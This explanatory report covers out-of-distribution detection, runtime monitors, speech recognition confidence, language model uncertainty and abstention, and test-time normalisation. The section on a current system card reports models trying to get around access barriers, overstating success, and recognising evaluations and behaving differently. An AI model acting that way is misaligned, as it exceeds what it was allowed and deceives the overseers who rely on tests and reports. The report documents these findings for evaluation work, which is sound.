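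### AUROC and the false positive rate

Researchers compare detectors with two measures. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Hendrycks and Gimpel explain is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%. Switching which group counts as positive doesn't change the AUROC if the scores are also reversed, because every comparison stays the same.

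The second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), does depend on that choice. Liu and colleagues, like most of the field, count *familiar* inputs as positive, so a true positive is a familiar input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an unfamiliar input that it accepts. An FPR95 of 60% means that a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 60% of unfamiliar ones. FPR95 is therefore the rate at which the detector misses unfamiliar inputs, although an operator might easily read "false positive" as "false alarm".

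Neither measure depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The detector flags the other 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, producing 495 false alarms. If its FPR95 is 40%, it catches 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs. Only 60 of its 555 flags, or about 11%, are correct.

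Even a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs at the same threshold would be right in only 17% of its flags, because the 495 false alarms would remain. A threshold that accepts 99% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to 99 but let more unfamiliar inputs through. If a tenth of inputs were unfamiliar instead of a hundredth, the original detector would be right in 57% of its flags. An operator therefore needs to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are before it can tell how much checking a detector will create.

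### Near and far cases in current benchmarks

Most test results come from image classifiers, and many were measured on OpenOOD, a public benchmark. *OpenOOD* (2022) divides unfamiliar images into near and far cases. Near images show new kinds of object in a style similar to the training images, while far images also come from a visibly different source. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects are near, and handwritten digits and house numbers are far.

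*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports figures for a recent detector built on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Such a detector needs only a list of class names, and an image counts as familiar if it belongs to one of those classes. Images of other things count as unfamiliar, even though CLIP may well have been trained on similar ones.

| Familiar classes | Near test set | AUROC | FPR95 | Far test set | AUROC | FPR95 |
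|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | NINCO, hand-picked difficult images | 84.2% | 60.9% | Textures | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 60.1% | Handwritten digits | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | 37.3% | Handwritten digits | 100% | 0% |

The detector separates digits from photographs of animals and vehicles almost perfectly, but in the first two rows more than half of the near images pass. Progress on near cases is slow. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods and reports a gain of 0.5% in AUROC over the strongest earlier method on near cases for TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that an older method, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers, had an AUROC of 46.7% on near cases for CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing.

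On ImageNet, the gap between near and far is partly a matter of definition, because the benchmark sorts its ImageNet test sets by how hard they are to detect and not strictly by similarity of meaning, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The CIFAR results are better evidence that similarity itself makes inputs harder to detect. But *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a category of "extreme" cases, which are very dissimilar to the training data, and notes that some detectors still have difficulty with them.

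*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are hard to detect. The researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, such as fur, do not separate cats from dogs, and the training task did not require the network to learn any that do. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, where chance is 50%.

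Li and colleagues then measured how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the scores. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a simple classifier on features labelled as coming from familiar or unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have such labels for unfamiliar images, but even with them the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on hard test sets. The researchers treat the classifier's error as the lowest that any score based on those features could have. It was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

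Much of the rest of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular comparison. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed between test sets, so a developer could choose them only by knowing the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

A detector that does well on one kind of data may do badly on another. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar images. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. Replacing the underlying model while keeping the same images changed which detector did best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

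Their explanation matches the invented logits above. They call the height of the best match "level" and its lead over the other classes "sharpness". On photographs of bird species, level separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. The largest logit alone had an FPR95 of about 2%, compared with 23% for a softmax score. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful. On satellite images and line drawings, even the familiar images matched no class name sharply, and the softmax score did little better than guessing.

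De la Jara and colleagues suggest computing a detector's own score, the level and the sharpness for each image, converting each value to a percentile among familiar images, and using the lowest. An image then passes only if it looks ordinary on all three measures. This method cut the average FPR95 of the softmax score from 42.6% to 30.5%, which is still a high rate of misses. They also advise operators to check the worst result across domains as well as the average, and to retest the detector whenever the model or the kind of data changes.

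### Novelty or error as the target

All these tests score a detector on how well it recognises images from a new source. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target for safety. They study runtime monitors, components that check each of a model's predictions and reject some, and they want researchers to judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it removes. They call an input on which the model is wrong "out of model scope".

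They argue, in part, that novelty has no clear boundary. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs differ visibly from the training data, but the network is still right about four times in five, so a detector that flags them all will mostly discard correct answers. A prediction, by contrast, is either right or wrong, and anyone with labelled data can check which.

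They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar to flag exactly those. The 54 scenarios combined two networks and three image datasets with new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors). The detector missed only errors on familiar images. These made up more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios with new classes, and a larger share with altered images and attacks.

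In normal use, the share of missed errors could be much larger. Suppose that, of the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example, a system gets all 100 unfamiliar ones and 2% of the familiar ones wrong, for a total of 298 errors. A perfect novelty detector would catch 100 of them and miss the other 198.

The choice of target also affected which monitor scored best. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested, Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not come first when scored on novelty. It caught slightly more errors (77% instead of 75%) when they excluded the training images that the network had misclassified when setting its ranges.

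*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, aims to detect the model's errors. Li and colleagues keep the original aim of recognising inputs from another distribution, but argue that the usual scores measure something else. Softmax and energy scores reflect uncertainty about which label applies, and distance scores reflect whether the features are unusual. An ImageNet photograph that contains several objects is familiar, but the network should be uncertain about its label. Uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects.

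Li and colleagues report problems with the common remedies. One is to train the network to be uncertain on a collection of outside images. In their test, this improved detection on most sets of new objects but cut the network's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%. Another is to add an "anything else" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. When a shift doesn't change the correct label, they would often prefer a model that handles the input well to one that flags it.

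Judging monitors by how well they catch a model's errors requires labelled examples of the conditions in which the system will work. An operator may have none for an unforeseen sensor fault. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, provide evidence that novelty still matters in such cases in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Their model finds the runway in images taken during landing. They compared a simple image check with a network check. The image check measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. The network check, a version of Outside-the-Box, examines the model's internal values. The table gives percentages of all test images.

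| Test images | Model wrong | Errors that pass the image check | Errors that pass the network check | Correct answers lost to the image check | Correct answers lost to the network check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 19.2% | 31.1% | 7.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 67.9% | 11.4% |
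| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 76.9% | 18.4% | 8.5% |

On unaltered images, the two checks removed about the same number of errors, but the network check discarded fewer than half as many correct answers as the image check. With strong noise, the network check let nearly all the errors through. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the check's dependence on the model, since whatever disturbs the model can disturb the check too. The image check caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. It also rejected almost every image with light noise, even though the model was still right about two thirds of the time. Neither check helped much with medium frosted blur.

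Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should apply novelty checks first, then error checks to the inputs that pass. They combined both with a third check on the aircraft's position and attitude. On unaltered images, the combination cut errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but it also discarded correct answers on 31.1%, a loss they consider too great for safety-critical use. An operator with labelled data can measure this trade-off for known conditions and judge the checks by the errors they remove. For conditions without labelled data, a crude novelty check may be the only protection, and it is worth having only if the operator can tolerate losing many correct answers while it is active.

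*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another check for landing systems, which would discard a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. This is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident answer for the wrong reasons.

### What is known for speech

Speech recognisers complicate these scores because they produce a sequence of decisions. Scoring a whole recording means combining many probabilities, and an average can hide a single wrong word. In the recogniser that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, most time steps produce a blank symbol and the speech sounds appear as brief spikes, so an average over all steps would mainly reflect the blanks. Flagging individual words can cause many false alarms. If a threshold accepts 95% of correct words and the flags are independent, it will flag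 at least one word in about 40% of perfectly transcribed ten-word sentences.

In the transcript "what Apple trained at", from Hernandez and colleagues, the wrong word had a higher confidence than the correct words on either side, so a confidence threshold applied to each word would not have flagged only the wrong word.

Developers can train a separate confidence module, a small model that learns from labelled examples to estimate whether each word is right. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) compares such a module with the softmax probability. On clear audiobook recordings, the module reduced the equal error rate for words from 21.6% to 16.4%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong words accepted equals the share of correct words rejected.) The module roughly halved the equal error rate for whole utterances.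 But its relative advantage shrank as the speech became less like the training data, because it had learned only from familiar speech. A confidence module trained on typical speakers may therefore help least with severe dysarthria, where the clinic needs it most.

Distance scores do not depend on the recogniser's confidence. *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour score to sound and speech classifiers. These classifiers choose one label for each recording, a simpler task than transcription.

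Researchers have also built detectors for dysarthria. *Automated detection of pronunciation errors in non-native English speech employing deep learning* (2022) describes one trained on labelled recordings of people with and without the condition. On speakers left out of training, its best version correctly classified 85.3% of single words, and an earlier version correctly classified 93% of speakers. *Interpretable Dysarthric Speaker Adaptation based on Optimal-Transport* (2022) reports 95% accuracy using a measure of how closely a new speaker resembles each training speaker. The measure comes from a method for adapting the speech recogniser to the new speaker.

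Accuracies like these come from datasets in which dysarthria is common. Suppose a telephone service has 10,000 callers, 100 of whom have dysarthria, and a detector correctly classifies 93% of callers both with and without it. The detector will flag 93 callers with dysarthria and 693 without, so only about 12% of its flags will be correct.

Detecting dysarthria is also a poor way to detect transcription errors. In the September 2025 test, commercial services transcribed most sentences from mildly affected speakers perfectly, so a detector that flagged all such speakers would mostly interrupt people whose speech had been transcribed correctly. It could also miss callers with conditions that were absent from its training data, such as a stutter.

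A clinic that has patients' recordings with reference transcripts can test a detector directly. It decides which errors matter, for example a changed drug name or a word error rate above 30%. Then, for each level of speech impairment, it counts how many bad transcripts and how many good ones the detector flags. The mix of impairment levels in the test should match the clinic's real patients, because including too many severely affected speakers will make the flags look more reliable than they will be in use.

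## Unfamiliar inputs to language models

Developers build an OOD detector for images from a training set they can inspect, but operators of a general-purpose language model can't inspect most of its training data because the provider keeps it private. The data are also so broad that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given request lies outside them.

### What providers disclose about the training data

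Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and names Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub and Hugging Face as sources. It describes the rest in general terms: licensed material, pages gathered by Anthropic's own crawler, some user conversations, AI-generated text and physical texts. It contrasts English, Chinese, French and Spanish with languages of "comparably lower volumes", such as Basque, Breton and Korean. It gives no share for any language, although Breton has only a tiny fraction of Korean's tens of millions of speakers. A clinic with Breton-speaking patients can therefore tell from the summary that the training data included some Breton, but not whether it included enough for the model to handle the language well.

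The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The section doesn't give the data's size, languages or end date.

Full access to the training data would not settle whether an input is unfamiliar to a language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that web-scale training blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adds that a detector cannot learn to separate the two where they overlap. Familiarity is a matter of degree. If forty web pages out of billions use a certain dialect, the dialect is in the training data, but the model may have learned very little of it.

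### Intended use and novelty

People use "out of domain" both for requests outside a system's purpose and for requests unlike its training data. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Out-of-Domain Detection* combines the two in its definition, which covers inputs outside a system's "intended domain or capabilities". It gives the example of a diabetes chatbot that should deflect questions about unrelated conditions. A question about migraine is outside that chatbot's purpose, even though any large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the condition. If a user asks about an insulin pump that went on sale last week, the question is within the chatbot's purpose, but the training data cannot contain the answer.

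Operators decide a system's intended use, and they can write it down without seeing any training data. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats even technically correct advice as a fault if it falls outside that use. Its example is an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to explain the software but is asked about treatment.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a working filter for intended use at a help desk for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Before the system searches its documents, a language model labels each message as on-topic or off-topic. Questions about submissions and data formats pass, as do greetings, while sales pitches and job applications do not. The model that writes the answers has a separate instruction to state when the retrieved documents are insufficient. This is closer to a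 check for novelty, but it concerns the help desk's documents, not the model's training data.

Running a language model on every message takes time and money. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce both for a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. The system's existing classifier sorts requests into known types, and a fine-tuned language model checks whether a request is out of scope only when the classifier is uncertain. This design misses out-of-scope requests that the classifier confidently assigns to a known type, because they never reach the language model.

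Test questions for such filters should include borderline and disguised cases. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot for children's nutrition that is asked about diagnosing diabetes in adults, a related topic outside its scope. The benchmark also disguises off-topic questions as routine work, for instance by presenting the possible answers as ticket labels or claim categories. But even a filter that catches all of these would let the question about the new insulin pump through.

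### Likelihood and distance

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so it can also score how expected a user's request is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had chosen among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a stand-in for novelty because most models' training data are unavailable. It checked this on OLMo, whose training data are public, and found that perplexity corresponded closely to how often a statement's phrases occurred in the data.

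Rare words raise perplexity sharply, even in a clear sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested sentences that illustrate 67 grammatical patterns, using words that ranged from common to rare. In every base model (a language model not yet trained to follow instructions), the average log probability per word in grammatical sentences fell steadily as the words became rarer, by 2.58 between the most common group and the rarest. A threshold on likelihood could therefore flag a simple question because it contains an unusual surname or drug name. It would probably miss "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", which has a false premise but uses only common words.

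Operators who cannot get token probabilities can instead convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far it lies from the nearest of their stored past requests. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that receives a cooking recipe. That model's training set is narrow, so distance from news articles indicates novelty. For a general-purpose model, the operator's past requests are a poor substitute for the training data. A recipe sent to the diabetes chatbot would be far from past requests but familiar to the model, so distance mainly helps operators check whether requests fit the intended use.

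Averaging over all tokens can hide one strange word in a long request, as it can in a transcript. *AP-OOD* uses information from the individual tokens and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. Disguised requests like those in *OffTopicEval* may still look close to ordinary ones because they use the domain's vocabulary. An unfamiliar input can still get a correct answer, so Flehmig and colleagues propose showing a human supervisor the system's internal operations along with the alert. Their proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it.

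### Disagreement between repeated answers

An operator can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, a method by Farquhar and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In a typical procedure, described in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the operator generates five answers with some randomness, puts two answers in the same group if a second model classifies each as implying the other, and computes the entropy over the groups.

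Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and the five invented answers are "St. Louis", "It was St. Louis, Missouri", "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis", "Paris" and "Chicago". The three that name St. Louis form one group, with a share of 0.6. Paris and Chicago have 0.2 each. With $p_c$ as the share of group $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

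Without grouping, all five answers would count as different and the entropy would be $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, the highest value that five answers can give. The entropy would be zero if all five named the same city and were grouped together. The operator uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold, then sends any question whose entropy exceeds it to a person.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a case in which repetition exposed an error. A small Qwen model chose D on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The entropy of its token probabilities was 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty. Five repeated answers were D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Both figures cannot come from the same probabilities, because a model that gave D nearly all the probability would almost always repeat D. The repeated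 answers must have come from different settings, perhaps with more randomness. A threshold set under one configuration will not suit another, so an operator should keep the sampling settings fixed.

Five answers are also a small sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that the standard calculation underestimates the true entropy. If a model spread its answers evenly over 20 meanings, the true entropy would be 4.32 bits, but the calculation can give at most 2.32 bits from five answers. More samples reduce the error but require more computation for every question.

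Taking more samples doesn't help when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, a limitation that *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes as common. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal values, reached 0.77 to 0.92. TruthfulQA is a hard test for semantic entropy because it targets errors that models learn from people and repeat confidently. Probes need labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

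### The model's own statement of confidence

Asking the model how sure it is takes little extra compute and works with any service. But the reply is also generated text, and it may not match the model's token probabilities or internal values. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal values indicated whether a problem was solvable, but their answers often omitted that a problem was unsolvable.

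Models can also overstate what they have done. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated coding tasks, a monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of them. These flags cover several kinds of misbehaviour, including overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, so the share with overstated confidence alone is smaller.

An operator can instead use a probability and ignore the wording of the model's answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with two such signals. One is P(True), the model's probability that an answer it has proposed is true. The other is P(IK), short for "I know", an estimate of whether the model can answer the question. The operator has to check these numbers against labelled examples from its own use before relying on them, as with a speech recogniser's confidence.

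### Familiar material in an unfamiliar form

A model may handle a task in its usual form but fail when the form changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests this by rewording true and false statements in several ways, treating each way as a separate distribution shift. It measures how well probes and P(True) still separate true from false as perplexity rises, and concludes that the internal signs of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training data. The conclusion stayed the same when phrase counts replaced perplexity. The paper's main example, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. For operators, a check that works on textbook questions still needs to be tested on questions in users' own words.

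Small changes to an instruction can also have large effects. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) asked models from three families to answer without commas or without the word "the", and their answers shrank to a minimum. The paper attributes the collapse to poor planning rather than to the improbability of full answers that obey the rule. The models could produce such answers in two passes, and perplexity under the corresponding base models showed that they were about as likely as ordinary text. The minimal answers were no more likely than the full ones, so a likelihood check would have given no warning of the collapse.

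An operator can test how a model handles something new by inventing it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any confident explanation is made up. It reports that a model's behaviour on these concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. The method also works when the training data is private, because a newly invented drug or device cannot be in it. It is less informative about rare languages and dialects, where grammar and spelling change as well as vocabulary. A clinic that expects patients who speak a rare dialect needs test questions from people who speak it.

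### Questions that a model should decline

Some questions have no good answer, however much a model has learned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining from answering such questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets.

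The benchmark also contains answerable questions, because a model that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sampled 8,220 prompts from it, of which 3,678 (44.7%) were unanswerable. On that sample, a model that always answered would make the right choice between answering and declining 55.3% of the time. A single accuracy figure can therefore look respectable for a model that never declines, so an operator should ask separately how many unanswerable questions the model declined and how many answerable ones.

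*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trains a model to reply "I don't know" and adds a sentence to each prompt stating the reward for that reply, from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that maximises its expected reward should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated reward. An operator could then make the model more cautious by raising the reward stated in the prompt. The benchmark does not quite fit this aim because it divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. It counts declining an answerable question as a mistake, even when the model declines because the question is too difficult, as intended.

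*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* explains why the uncertainty signals above are not enough. It sorts results into correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions, and finds that the signal that separates correct from wrong answers does not identify the unanswerable questions. If asked five times when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a model might give the year of his only one each time. The semantic entropy would be zero, so a threshold on it would let the answer through. An operator therefore needs a check on the question as well as the answer.

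The 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have improved in some respects. OpenAI gave its models tasks that required a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Factual questions remain difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model had the best score on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. Two models with the same score could need very different supervision, because the score doesn't show how often a model abstains. If a right answer counts as plus one, a wrong answer as minus one and a refusal as zero, a model could score 54 by getting 77%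 of questions right and 23% wrong, or by getting 54% right and declining the other 46%.

### Test and real use in a current system card

A system card reports a provider's tests of a model. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised it later that month. The figures here describe GPT-6 Astra, not the next models, which OpenAI covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

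OpenAI built many of the safety tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." To test factual accuracy, it used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported errors, and it expects much higher error rates there than in ordinary use. This selection can also exaggerate the new model's improvement over earlier ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those earlier models, the test includes questions that Sol is known to have got wrong, and a successor of equal quality would probably do better on them. The card gives no factual error rate for a typical sample of conversations.

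OpenAI also reports tests on situations outside the model's training distribution, several of which it created after training. In one, the model meets a barrier, such as a message denying access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A test created after training can't have been in the training data, but it may resemble tasks that were. OpenAI can check for such similarities, but outsiders have to rely on what it reports.

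The test closest to real use was a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn, had the new model, GPT-6 Astra, write that turn, and used another language model to imitate the software tools' responses. A judge model that compared the simulated version with the original mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards these results mainly as evidence about internal use "due to distribution shifts between internal and external deployments". The shift would be far larger for a clinic's patients than for another group of programmers.

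A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% to 50.6% of its samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. These counts may be too low. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it.

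Tests can also differ from real use by leaving out safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, and OpenAI did the same in many of its tests. These results describe the model without the filters that customers encounter, which may block some harmful answers and some legitimate requests.

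The Astra card's sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment give no results by language or dialect and don't identify subjects with little training data. Operators who need that information have to collect it themselves. A useful test set for the diabetes chatbot would combine real patients' questions in their own wording, the same questions with an essential detail removed, and questions about invented drugs.

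## How normalisation and adaptation without labels work, and how they fail

A clinic whose recogniser does badly on its patients may have thousands of recordings but no correct transcripts. Test-time adaptation uses such unlabelled inputs to change a deployed model, its stored state or its prediction rule. Some methods only rescale the numbers inside the model, while others update its parameters. Most need access to the model's internals, so a clinic that buys transcripts from a commercial service depends on the provider to run them. (Further training on recordings with correct transcripts is fine-tuning, which a later section covers.)

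### Rescaling a feature

Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, rescales each feature inside the network to a standard mean and spread. For a feature value $z$,

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad z' = \gamma\hat{z} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the network computes the mean and variance from each batch of examples and keeps a running average of both. Once deployed, it normally uses these stored averages instead.

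Suppose a feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, but a new camera changes both to 2. Normalising a reading of 4 with the stored training statistics gives $(4-0)/1 = 4$, a value that later layers rarely received in training. Normalising it with statistics from the new camera's images gives $(4-2)/2 = 1$, an ordinary value. Recomputing the statistics requires no labels and doesn't change the network's learned parameters.

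Speech engineers similarly compute the mean and standard deviation of each acoustic feature over a speaker's recordings, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This removes constant differences, such as the effect of a microphone, before the recogniser processes the speech. Normalisation can't restore a consonant that the speaker doesn't pronounce. It also needs enough speech, because the average over a two-second command reflects the words as much as the voice.

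In *Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units*, San Roman, Khentout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adapting with too little speech. They trained models on speakers of one sex and adapted them to the other, using a small network to compute each group's scale and shift from a summary of its recordings. Without adaptation, the models placed a sound closer to a different sound than to the same sound from another speaker 11.86% of the time. Adapting only the normalisation raised this error rate to 15.22% with two minutes of speech from one new speaker and lowered it to 9.76% with two hours from 60 speakers. This method is more elaborate than subtracting a speaker's mean, so the simpler method may need different amounts of speech.

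Large speech models generally use layer normalisation instead. It computes the mean and spread afresh for each input, across all the input's features (for speech, usually at one moment), so it stores no training statistics that an operator could replace. If every feature rises by 10, from (1, 2, 3) to (11, 12, 13), the normalised values stay at (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If only the last feature rises by 10, they become (−0.80, −0.61, 1.41), so a change in one feature distorts the normalised values of the other two. Layer normalisation also has a learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which several adaptation methods change.

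In *E-BATS*, Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) compared the internal features that speech models compute from clean recordings with those they compute under other conditions. With artificial noise, the features' mean shifted 7.8 times as much as their covariance. With a different speaking style, the ratio was only 2.0, and the mean shifted about an eighth as far as it did with noise. A correction to the mean therefore has less shift to remove when the style changes. The comparison did not include dysarthric speech.

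### When the mix of patients changes

Replacing the statistics works if the mean moved because the measurements changed. But the mean also moves when the mix of people changes. Suppose a test reads 0 for a typical healthy person and 2 for a typical ill one, and half the people in the training data were ill. The mean and the spread are both 1. Normalisation turns the best cut-off, a reading of 1, into 0, and the model labels everyone above 0 as ill.

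A specialist clinic then adopts the test, and 90% of its patients are ill. The mean rises to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and the spread falls to $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$. If the clinic replaces the training statistics with its own, the normalised cut-off of 0 corresponds to a reading of 1.8. A patient with a reading of 1.7 gets a normalised value of $(1.7-1.8)/0.6 = -0.17$, and the model misses the illness. With the training statistics, the value would have been 0.7 and the model would have labelled the patient correctly. In a clinic where everyone was ill, the cut-off would move to 2, and the model would label about half the patients healthy because their readings were slightly below average.

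An operator cannot tell from the mean and spread alone whether the replacement is right. A badly calibrated instrument that reads 1.2 for healthy people and 2.4 for ill ones, in equal numbers, also produces a mean of 1.8 and a spread of 0.6. The new cut-off is then correct, and a patient with a reading of 1.7 is probably healthy. A plot of the readings would distinguish the two cases, with peaks at 0 and 2 in one and at 1.2 and 2.4 in the other. In real data, the readings of healthy and ill patients overlap more, so the operator may need some labelled patients to tell which case applies.

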